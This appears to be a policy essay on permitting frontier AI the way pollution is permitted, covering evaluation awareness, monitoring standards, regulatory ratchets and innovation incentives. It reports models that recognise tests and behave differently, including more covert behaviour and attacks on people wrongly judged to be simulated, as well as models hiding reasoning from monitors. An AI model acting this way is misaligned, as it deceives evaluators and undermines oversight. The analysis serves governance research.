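In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In another test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. These models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. In random pairs of one test transcript and one real transcript, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did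 best.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research as direct evidence. The model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* concludes that awareness of being tested affects the properties that safety tests are meant to measure.

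The error can also occur in the opposite direction. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

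This seems right, and it means an authority cannot fix the problem by adding a standard margin to every test result, because suspicion may make one model behave better than it would in real use and another behave worse. Anthropic has begun to measure how often suspicion affects behaviour. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge model concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, and such an estimate would matter more for a permit than the 43% figure.

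Test awareness may also be most common in the scenarios that matter most to the authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. It did so more often in scenarios that involved shutdown or a high degree of autonomy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

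The authority might ask applicants to show that their models rarely recognise tests. But Li and colleagues found that a question that brings out awareness in one model can work no better than chance on another, and that the ranking can change depending on which model produced the real-use transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

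Pollution regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Measuring real use is probably the remedy in both cases. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

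### When a score decides the permit

Today's tests mostly inform decisions that developers make themselves. If permission to release a product worth billions of dollars depended on a test score, the developer would have a strong reason to improve the score in the cheapest way it could.

Suppose the permit allowed models to mention that they might be in a test in at most 10% of runs. A developer could meet this limit by making its tests more realistic, which would be useful, or by training the model to stop mentioning its suspicions, which would be easier but would leave the authority worse informed than before. The second outcome could happen even without bad intentions, because Anthropic has already found that Mythos 5 does not always verbalise its awareness of tests. A limit on suspicious passages in written reasoning would have the same weakness. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably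 less reasoning once it told them about a monitor.

A developer could also manipulate a breach count by hiring mediocre testers or paying them badly. But the authority can check the result by hiring better testers, and anyone can recognize a successful attack. A good alignment score is harder to check, because the next test may have the same flaw as the last.

The authority could keep some tests secret, change them often and run them itself. These precautions would slow the problem down, but they would also make decisions less predictable. Developers would complain, with some justification, that they could not design a model to meet a standard they had never seen. But if nobody states a numerical threshold in advance, a developer can decide what counts as crossing it after seeing the results, as Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's undefined biology threshold shows.

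### What the permit would require

In the final step, the authority turns its choices into conditions. For biological weapons it can set a numerical limit:

> In an attack test run by the authority, the developer must show with 95% confidence that high-risk breaches are below 0.01 per thousand queries, while the safeguards refuse no more than 0.1% of a standard set of ordinary conversations. The developer must pass again before any major change to the model or its safeguards. It may use any safeguards that meet the limit.

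The numbers are only examples, but a limit of this size could be enforced. Testers would have to send about 300,000 queries without a single breach, and two of the four exercises that Cunningham and colleagues describe were considerably larger. The second and third designs in their table averaged just under 0.01, but neither had strong enough results to pass with the required confidence. The last sentence of the condition would be the most useful for research, because it would let a developer with a completely different method qualify by passing the same test.

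For the agent, the authority has to fall back on a work-practice standard:

> Whenever the agent can run code or reach outside systems, the developer must have a separate monitor that reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop it. The developer must keep logs that the agent cannot alter. Each month it must simulate misconduct and report how much the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. It must report every unsanctioned action that affects outsiders. It must extend the agent's access in stages and obtain the authority's approval for each stage.

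This condition also contains numbers, but they measure the monitor's performance on staged misconduct and do not set a limit on misalignment. The authority could say very little about how much the procedure reduces misalignment.

As in air permits, the authority could accept an equivalent method, such as a different monitor that caught as much staged misconduct with no more false alarms. It would have much more trouble accepting a new training method that made the agent less likely to misbehave, or an interpretability method that could detect a hidden goal. Either might be worth far more than a better monitor, but neither would improve the score, and the authority could not take the developer's word that it was equivalent. The permit would therefore reward progress on monitoring more reliably than progress on alignment.

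Other hazards should divide in a similar way. A numerical limit is plausible where an outsider attacks the system and independent graders can recognise success. That covers help with chemical weapons, and probably prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an agent. Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks so far on one external benchmark of prompt injection. A limit on hacking is harder to set because defenders and criminals look for the same software flaws, so it would depend on a contestable line between research and attack. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but admits that its classifiers still block some benign uses.

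Where the danger is a tendency of the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or deliberately underperforming on safety research, only a work-practice standard seems possible for now. Better evaluations could move a hazard from this group to the other. That would improve the permit as well as advance research, because an authority could then reward any technique that lowered the measured tendency.

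### Refusing the best available

The applicant has now accepted the best classifier and the best monitor, which is all that a technology-based standard requires. Both may still be inadequate. AISI's testers have found a way around every system they tested, and the best available monitor may miss many of the simpler escapes.

The authority therefore needs a separate power to refuse a permit, like the air-quality check on the cement works or the stricter rule in the Kalkar decision. For biology, it might refuse to let the public use a model above the CB-2 threshold unless the model's safeguards had withstood attacks for much longer than the standard test requires. One successful attack could cause a catastrophe, so a low average breach rate would provide little assurance of safety.

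For the agent, using this power means deciding how much risk is too much when nobody can measure it, which is the problem the technique permit was supposed to avoid. The authority could make that decision easier by listing events that block a release until the developer has explained them. These would include an unsanctioned attack on outsiders during testing, or independent evaluators concluding that they cannot assess the model's alignment because it recognises their tests. An air permit defaults to the strictest control, but this one would default to no release, because the missing evidence is evidence that the model is safe.

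## How the minimum rises, and why it stalls

The permit sketched above required a developer to keep high-risk breaches below 0.01 per thousand attack queries. Suppose a competitor applies three months later. If AI permits worked like air permits, the competitor would start from the best result so far and have to match it or explain on the record why it could not. If it did better, its result would become the starting point for the next applicant.

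This kind of feedback loop, called a ratchet, is the main reason to think that a rule about existing methods could produce better ones. Pollution regulators have built several, some of which have tightened standards considerably, while others have barely tightened them in decades.

### From one permit to the next

In American air permits, the minimum rises through the RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse, the database where applicants look for possible controls. (RACT, reasonably available control technology, is a milder standard for existing plants in polluted areas.) When a state issues a permit, it sends the EPA a record of the control and the limit. The next company planning a similar plant finds the entry and has to match the limit or, under BACT, justify falling short.

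The loop works only if somebody files the record. In 1990 Congress required states to submit control data from permits in polluted areas, and in 1996 the EPA proposed adding that requirement to its regulations, but entries for BACT permits have remained largely voluntary. The database can also spread low standards, as it seems to have done with the carbon dioxide permits that listed no feasible controls.

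The Los Angeles air regulator, AQMD, has run two versions of the loop. For large polluters, it adds new permits to a published list that its staff consult when they decide the next case, so the minimum can change with every permit. For smaller polluters, it publishes fixed requirements for more than 100 categories of equipment. These change only when the agency revises its guidelines, and an applicant normally has to meet the ones in force when its application was complete. Since 2000, the agency has had to consider cost before tightening them.

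A minimum that rises case by case also needs a supply of applicants. If nobody builds a new cement works for ten years, no permit writer gets a chance to ask for a better control. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so the minimum for AI could rise much faster than the one for cement.

### Gas turbines

Limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines show how much such a loop can tighten a standard. In 1979 the EPA's first national standard allowed large utility turbines about 75 parts per million (ppm), and somewhat more for efficient machines. In the 1990 manual's example of a plant that recovers heat from its exhaust, the best control reached 9 ppm. In 1999 California licensed Sutter, a large power plant of this type, at 2.5 ppm, and the state's Air Resources Board recommended similar limits for other such plants. Permits at 2 ppm became common in polluted areas over the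 next few years.

These limits apply to different types of plant and use different averaging periods, but those differences can't explain a thirtyfold drop in twenty years. The national standard tightened much more slowly. The EPA's 2006 revision allowed the largest new gas-fired turbines 15 ppm, six times the limit at Sutter.

In the late 1990s, a small power plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles, tried a new catalyst that removed nitrogen oxides without ammonia. Its emissions fell to about 2 ppm, and in 1998 the EPA's regional office accepted that level as achieved in practice. Later plants had to come close to it, and most did so with better versions of an older method, selective catalytic reduction. Because the permits set an emissions limit and let applicants choose the method, an invention at one small plant led to improvements in a rival technology.

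Turbines were a favourable case. Instruments in the chimney recorded emissions continuously, so a plant's results were hard to dispute. A building boom around 2000 brought many applicants, and many of them wanted to build in polluted areas, where cost has little bearing on what a permit requires. An AI authority would have comparable measurements for only a few hazards.

### A formula for hazardous pollutants

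For toxic air pollutants, Congress tried to make the ratchet more mechanical. The 1990 amendments told the EPA to calculate each industry's minimum from the performance of its cleanest plants:

- A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.
- Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% of plants for which the EPA has data.
- If the industry has fewer than 30 plants, existing plants must match the average of the best five.

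The EPA sets these minimums without considering cost, but it must weigh cost if it requires more. For existing plants, the formula leaves out any that reached the LAER level only shortly before the EPA wrote the standard.

The formula is less demanding in a small industry. The EPA averages the 12 cleanest plants out of 100, but if there are only 20, it averages the five cleanest, which is a quarter of the industry. This would be a problem for AI, because the European Code's drafters expected its strictest duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies. If a permit covered five developers, the "best five" would be all of them, and the minimum would be the industry average. An AI version would need to average two or three companies at most, or use only the best one.

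The EPA also has to apply the formula only once. It must review each standard every eight years and revise it as necessary, taking account of new technology. But the D.C. Circuit held in 2008 and again in 2013 that the agency doesn't have to recalculate the minimum at these reviews. So a plant that later beats the standard doesn't automatically raise it for other plants.

### Standards that stopped moving

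US water law depends even more on the agency taking the initiative. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the EPA sets national discharge limits for each industry, based on what the best available technology can achieve. Permit writers copy these limits into permits that last up to five years. The EPA must review the limits regularly but revises them only if it considers that appropriate. If it doesn't revise them, each renewed permit repeats the old limits. The EPA last revised the limits for petroleum refineries, for example, in 1985.

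The EPA went from 1982 to 2015 without revising its wastewater limits for power plants that burn fuel to make steam. When it revised them in 2015, it left the requirements almost unchanged for two kinds of wastewater: "legacy" wastewater, which plants had produced before the new limits took effect, and leachate, the liquid that seeps out of coal-ash landfills and ponds. For both, the agency declared that the best available technology was a settling pond, where solids sink to the bottom. In the same rule, it found that ponds did little to remove dissolved metals, and it required much better treatment for other wastewater.

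Environmental groups sued, and in 2019 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA*. The EPA had said it lacked the data to choose anything better for legacy wastewater, but the court held that this did not justify keeping a method the agency itself considered ineffective. For leachate, the court held that the EPA had confused the best available technology standard with an older, weaker one in the same law. It sent both parts of the rule back, and the EPA issued replacements in 2024.

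The ruling matters for AI because an authority will often lack the data to compare a new safeguard with an old one. If that were enough reason to keep the old one, the minimum would stop rising wherever measurement was poor. But the case also shows how slowly courts correct the problem. Nine years passed between the EPA's decision to rely on ponds and the decision that replaced it.

The European Union has a timetable that should prevent this kind of neglect. Under the industrial emissions directive, the Commission should aim to revise each industry's reference document within eight years of the previous version. Existing plants then have four years to comply with the new conclusions. Even if everyone kept to this schedule, existing plants could have twelve years to match a technique that became available just after a revision.

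Revisions have often taken longer. The Commission published its reference document for large combustion plants in 2006 and adopted new conclusions in 2017, with compliance due in 2021. The gap was from 2003 to 2022 for textile mills and from 2005 to 2023 for slaughterhouses. Part of the delay improves the result, since each revision collects data from plants across Europe and lets governments, industry and environmental groups dispute it. The first new conclusions also had to wait for the 2010 directive, which gave them more legal force.

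A cycle of that length would be useless for AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first frontier safety policy to September 2023, so written safety frameworks are only three years old. The fixed cycle in ARI's blueprint would have to be far shorter.

Turbine limits tightened because each application required a new decision. Water limits and toxic-air standards change only when an agency with limited staff starts a rulemaking, and anyone who dislikes the result can sue. The minimum for AI permits would probably rise faster if each application could change it, though the requirements would be less predictable.

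### Three rules applied to AI safety frameworks

Developers have already copied one another's safety policies to some extent without any permit requiring it. METR counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies by December 2025. All twelve policies described safeguards for released models, eleven described protections against model theft, and only eight set conditions for halting development.

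These counts show which topics a policy covers, but not how much it commits the company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025, revised March 2026) examines the same twelve companies' documents more closely, scoring each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

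The scores measure written commitments, not practice. They ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 51%.

We can use these numbers to try out three versions of a ratchet. The "best five" row averages the five highest scores in each column.

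| Minimum | Overall | Governance | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median today | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Average of the best five | 26% | 34% | 24% |
| Match the best company | 34% | 49% | 28% |
| Combine every best practice | 51% | 75% | 28% |

Setting the minimum at the average of the best five companies, as the hazardous-pollutant formula does for existing plants, would require ten of the twelve to improve, all but Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). If the authority recalculated the average after everyone had caught up, the minimum would rise to 29%, then 31%, and eventually approach 34%. Requiring every company to match the best one, as LAER and the formula for new plants do, would raise the minimum to 34% at once, but Anthropic would not have to improve under either rule.

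Only the composite pushes the leader to improve, because even the best company can learn from the others. Stelling and colleagues considered five companies to be at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside this group. Amazon described its protections against model theft in the most detail, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk.

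A composite can be unfair if the practices don't fit together. Industry lawyers have made this complaint about the hazardous-pollutant standards. The EPA picks the cleanest plants separately for each pollutant, so an industry can face limits that no single plant meets. The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's approach in 2016. The objection seems weaker for governance, since a company can set up a risk committee and an audit team without either interfering with the other. It is stronger for technical safeguards. For example, a company that trains its model to hide nothing in its reasoning might get less out of a method designed for models that hide things there.

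All three rules eventually run out of practices to copy. Once every company had adopted every best practice, copying would end at 51%, and any further progress would have to come from something new.

How soon that happens depends on the subject. In governance, the composite is 55 points above the median. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and independent audits, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, the reported gap is only 11 points, which they think may reflect a lack of mature methods to adopt. A permit that spread existing methods could therefore improve governance a lot, but risk analysis much less.

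The contrast is probably a little less sharp than those figures imply. The 28% composite for risk analysis is exactly OpenAI's score, which would mean that no other company did better on any criterion that counted. But Meta's framework defined the outcomes it wanted to prevent more clearly than OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind did more to track outside changes in risk. Combining the detailed scores in the study's appendix gives about 39% for risk analysis, which would raise the overall composite to about 54%. Risk analysis would still have the lowest composite of the four groups.

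Companies could also do some of the missing risk analysis with existing techniques. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Yet Anthropic has measured how often attackers breach its classifiers, so it could commit to a maximum rate. For controlling a misaligned model, however, permits would have almost no existing techniques to spread. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and the frameworks mostly described research that companies hoped to do.

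These scores are not a reliable measure of safety. A company can break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. Another company may do more than it writes down. The scoring also gives credit for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking is also out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned it 34%.

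Raising the minimum based on companies' documents could even reward empty promises. Stelling and colleagues note that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious commitments easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. If the authority then required everyone to match those commitments, a company with little at stake would set the minimum for the rest. An AI authority would therefore have to check inside a company that it was keeping a commitment before holding others to it, as the Los Angeles regulator does with emission limits.

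### When the comparison runs downward

LAER compares each applicant with the best performer. Several developers' frameworks do nearly the reverse by letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that type of danger. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

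Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks, and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 80%. The last condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped 81%. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent some of that drop, but it gets easier to satisfy as competitors get worse, because a reckless release has already made the world more dangerous. If every developer had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards towards the level of the weakest developer's, though not below it.

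OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A competitor that skipped such monitoring would have a considerable cost advantage, the kind of situation the clause anticipates. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

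Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in the previous version. The Meta framework they examined sets its highest threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, the first company to release such a model faces the strictest rule, but later companies may escape it because their models no longer enable anything unique.

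Anthropic has explained its reasons most fully. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's early policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

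The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide recommendations, but it promises to aim for them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Comparing itself with other developers can therefore raise Anthropic's safety standards as well as lower them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

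This is a reasonable argument about a single company's choices, but it leaves the minimum quite low. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It has since built a design that is harder to breach and much cheaper to run. Anthropic's policy would let it return to the old level of robustness without breaking its commitment, whereas a BACT-style permit would make the newer design the starting point for every applicant.

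Written commitments have already weakened in places. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, left out the thresholds and the testing commitment, and often replaced "would" with "may". Google DeepMind had a threshold that gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example, but replaced it with a vaguer reference to "historical rates".

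Stelling and colleagues do not conclude that the companies became less safe. A developer might revise a threshold because it was badly chosen, or improve its internal practice while publishing less about it. But without an explanation, an outsider can't tell these changes from a decline in safety. US water law handles this better, since it generally forbids a renewed permit from setting weaker limits than the old one, apart from listed exceptions.

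Competition doesn't always lead developers to lower their safety standards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It could do this even if its policy didn't require it, because Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The pause is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay that its competitors have not. But the pause doesn't raise the minimum for other developers, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

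A permit would remove much of the reason for clauses about competitors, because a developer could no longer gain by falling below the common minimum. Anthropic says its recommendations would probably be best carried out by third parties that govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. It also says countries should try to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. If only one country required permits, its developers would still compete with companies elsewhere, and they could use that competition to argue for a lower minimum, as they now do with one another.

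## Who profits from a better method under such a rule

The minimum can only rise if a company exceeds it, and a company that does so may raise its own future costs. An outside supplier with the same method would want the authority to require it across the industry. A rival company would want to copy the method cheaply or persuade the authority that it doesn't work.

### A firm that finds a cheaper method

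Suppose a firm must supply 5 units of pollution control a year at 10 each, so it pays 50. Its engineers then find a method that costs 6 a unit. If the standard stays at 5 units, the firm pays 30 and saves 20 a year. But if the authority notices that control has become cheaper and requires 9 units, the firm pays 54, which is 4 more than before the invention.

The firm could avoid this by shelving the method. It would do better still to use the method without disclosing it, meeting the old standard for 30 while the authority still believes that control costs 10 a unit. Disclosure leaves the firm 24 a year worse off than undisclosed use.

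Rivals complicate the calculation, because the tighter standard applies to them too. Suppose they can copy the method only imperfectly, at 8 a unit.

| Situation | Innovator pays | Each rival pays | Innovator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method shelved, 5 units required | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Method used secretly, 5 units required | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Method disclosed, 9 units required, rivals copy at 8 a unit | 54 | 72 | 18 |
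| Method disclosed, 9 units required, rivals cannot copy | 54 | 90 | 36 |

If the innovator can't use the method secretly, perhaps because inspectors would notice, it may well disclose it. The innovator then pays 4 more than if it had shelved the method, but each rival pays 22 more, and the innovator may win enough of their customers to profit overall. If the innovator can use the method secretly, it gains from disclosure only when rivals have great trouble copying the method.

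The innovator loses only if the authority raises the standard by a larger proportion than the innovator's unit cost falls. Here the break-even point is about 8.3 units, so a requirement of 8 would have left the firm slightly better off. Firms can't easily predict how high the new standard will be. Marin (1991), in *Firm incentives to promote technological change in pollution control*, points out that regulators typically choose targets fairly arbitrarily because they know so little about control costs.

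A delay before the standard rises helps the inventor, because one year of paying 30 makes up for five years of paying 54 afterward. Raising the standard slowly therefore rewards inventors more than raising it quickly, although it spreads their inventions more slowly. American air permits include some delay, because the inventor doesn't face the tighter requirement until it next applies for a permit. A frontier developer would apply far more often than a cement maker, so it would benefit much less from that delay.

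An outside supplier has no such worry. If it sells the method for 8 a unit and each unit costs it 6, five firms that need 5 units each bring it a profit of 50 a year. A standard of 9 units raises this to 90. The supplier gains from every firm the rule covers and every increase in the standard, so it has good reason to invent, and to exaggerate how well its product works. Suppliers have been very important in pollution control. Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, cites a finding that the machinery industry developed 81% of innovations for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5% of them itself.

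### Holding back or burdening rivals

Economists have modelled both the motive to hold back and the motive to burden rivals. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, examined technology-forcing rules that the regulator cannot commit to keeping unchanged. The model treats the industry as a single decision-maker and assumes that the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could invent. Under those conditions, the industry invests too little in research because poor results lead to an easier standard later. The model leaves out the motive to burden rivals, since a single decision-maker has none.

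Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, brings rival firms back into the analysis. In the model, a regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper compliance, the regulator sees the results and revises the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. The regulator applies one standard to all firms and tries to maximise social welfare. Everyone knows everyone's costs, and research produces predictable results. A firm can't hide a finished invention, but it can decide not to invest in one.

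In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator that might revise the standard invests nothing in innovation. Society gets 83% of the benefit that ideal regulation would bring, compared with 98% if the regulator can commit in advance. With two competing firms, society gets 99% even without a commitment. Neither firm holds back, because its rival could innovate and lead the regulator to impose a tougher standard on it.

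This result depends on how easily the firms can copy each other. When 40% of each firm's innovation leaks to its competitor, both innovate half as much as they would with no leakage. At 80%, they stop innovating. The result also depends on the firms being fairly evenly matched. If one has somewhat higher compliance costs, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep it competitive, and the stronger firm loses its reason to innovate. If the gap is wider, the stronger firm may innovate heavily to drive the weaker one out. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the formulas and numbers used, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

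Real companies seem to use rules this way. DuPont invested more than $400 million in substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, and supported the international agreement to phase them out. Smaller producers had no substitutes ready, and some analysts think DuPont hoped to win back market share. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's regulators its research on cleaner petrol without mentioning that it had applied for patents. The state adopted standards that overlapped with a critical part of a patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, describes firms that seek stricter rules for their own products by choosing what information to provide.

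### The carmakers' case

American carmakers may have removed the competition that Puller's result relies on. *Before the Muskie Act*, a detailed history on the car enthusiasts' site Ate Up With Motor, reports that in 1955 they agreed through their trade association to share certain pollution-control technology royalty-free. A carmaker that invented such technology could therefore expect little lasting advantage over the others. In 1958 an industry committee also endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any smog device.

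California then passed a law that rewarded delay in developing exhaust controls. From 1960, the state would require them only after a state board had approved at least two suitable devices, with a year's notice. In January 1964 the carmakers' committee adopted the goal of delaying compliance until the 1967 models.

Outside suppliers upset that plan. Four independent manufacturers had spent about $20 million developing devices, according to TIME's *Autos*, and the board approved all four in June 1964, which triggered the requirement for 1966 models. Within two months the carmakers announced that they could meet the deadline after all, mostly with their own systems. No carmaker ever fitted the four independent devices to new cars, so the suppliers got no new-car sales from the requirement they had triggered. California's health department complained in 1967 that the rejection of outside technology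 had removed much of the carmakers' incentive to keep developing their own.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents for them. TIME reported the government's claim that executives had lied when they said it was technologically impossible to put controls on all 1966 models. The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would inhibit the joint work on pollution that the government itself had encouraged.

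No court ever decided who was right. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, as the federal district court in Los Angeles noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. In October 1969 the court approved a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing. The internal memos are still fairly strong evidence that the companies coordinated their timing, but how much cleaner the air would have been without the delay is less clear. When California tested 532 cars from 1966 with the new controls, more than half exceeded the state's limits, so some of the industry's caution may have been justified.

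Chrysler's behaviour fits Puller's model better than Yao's. By 1962 it had developed a cheap set of engine adjustments, and it annoyed the other carmakers by testing the adjustments publicly and supplying cars to Los Angeles County. But when competitors later adopted the adjustments, they paid no royalties, because the 1955 agreement covered them.

The settlement ended that agreement. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the settlement, allowed carmakers to do joint research but still forbade them to agree to delay installation. AI developers could likewise research safety together without agreeing to delay using the results.

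### How a charge on pollution compares

Under a fixed standard, the innovating firm has no reason to remove a sixth unit of pollution. A charge on pollution would give it a reason. Suppose the firm pays 10 for every unit it emits. The old method also costs 10 a unit, so the firm does equally well by cleaning up or paying the charge. With the new method, each unit costs 6 to remove and saves 10, so removing 9 units brings a gain of 36. When the authority required the firm to remove the same 9 units, the firm ended up 4 worse off. But under the charge, the firm also pays for all the pollution it still emits.

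Economists have long used this sort of comparison to argue for charges. Downing and White (1986) compared how much an industry would save from a new method under charges, subsidies, standards and free tradable permits. Milliman and Prince (1989) also included permits that the government auctions. They ranked auctioned permits first as an incentive to adopt new technology, charges and subsidies second, and free permits and standards last. The ranking differed in some of the other situations they studied.

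Requate's survey explains why later theorists revised the list. Milliman and Prince calculated what the industry would save if every firm adopted the method. But as firms adopt it, the price of a permit falls, which benefits even firms that haven't adopted it. A firm that decides late therefore gains less from adopting and may prefer to buy cheap permits. Requate and Unold (2003) accounted for this and found that charges give a stronger incentive than permits if the regulator doesn't adjust its policy, and that free and auctioned permits are equally good. They also found that standards sometimes lead more firms to adopt than permits do. More adoption isn't always better, since a charge can lead firms to buy equipment that costs society more than it is worth.

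The ranking is less certain when firms are large enough to influence prices. Montero (2002) found that a standard can then give a stronger incentive than tradable permits, because a firm that cuts its costs takes business from competitors. Fischer, Parry and Pizer (2003) modeled one firm inventing and others imitating, and found no consistent ranking of charges and permits. Regulators may also lower a charge as control gets cheaper. Puller notes that this would reverse both motives, because the innovator would benefit from the lower charge but so would its rivals.

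Requate concludes that charges and permits usually do better than standards in competitive markets, but that the ranking is ambiguous in other markets. Frontier AI has few firms, so theory gives no firm reason to prefer a charge to a standard. An authority would also need something to count when setting a charge. It could perhaps charge for each breach that testers find in a developer's safeguards against biological weapons, which would reward improvements beyond the permit limit. It could not charge for misalignment without a way to measure it.

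### What AI developers would do with a better method

The AI companies that a permit would bind are also the main inventors of safety methods, and there are few independent suppliers. The companies' motive to hold back therefore matters more than it does for air pollution, where outsiders do much of the inventing. What the inventor does with the method also matters.

| Arrangement | Incentive for the inventor | Effect on other developers |
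|---|---|---|
| Publish the method | Little advantage from a tighter rule | They can adopt it cheaply |
| Keep both method and results secret | Keeps the saving and avoids a tighter rule | They learn nothing, and the minimum stays put |
| Disclose the results but not the method | Gains if rivals struggle to match them | They must invent their own |
| License the method | Earns more as the rule tightens | They can adopt it, but at a price |
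| Sell it as an independent supplier | Wants a strict rule that covers everyone | They may build their own instead |

Developers now publish a good deal of safety research, and no permit turns their results into a requirement. Under a ratchet, Anthropic's next model would have to match or beat the breach rates the company had published. That requirement probably wouldn't have deterred Anthropic from publishing its newest classifiers, because they are also much cheaper to run. Even under a much stricter limit, it might pay less than before.

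The incentives are different for a method that makes a model safer but costs more, like OpenAI's new monitoring. A developer that adopts such a method voluntarily can drop it later, but under a ratchet it might have to keep it. It would gain from disclosure only if its rivals found the method even more expensive. A ratchet could therefore discourage developers from trying costly safeguards, or at least from reporting that they work.

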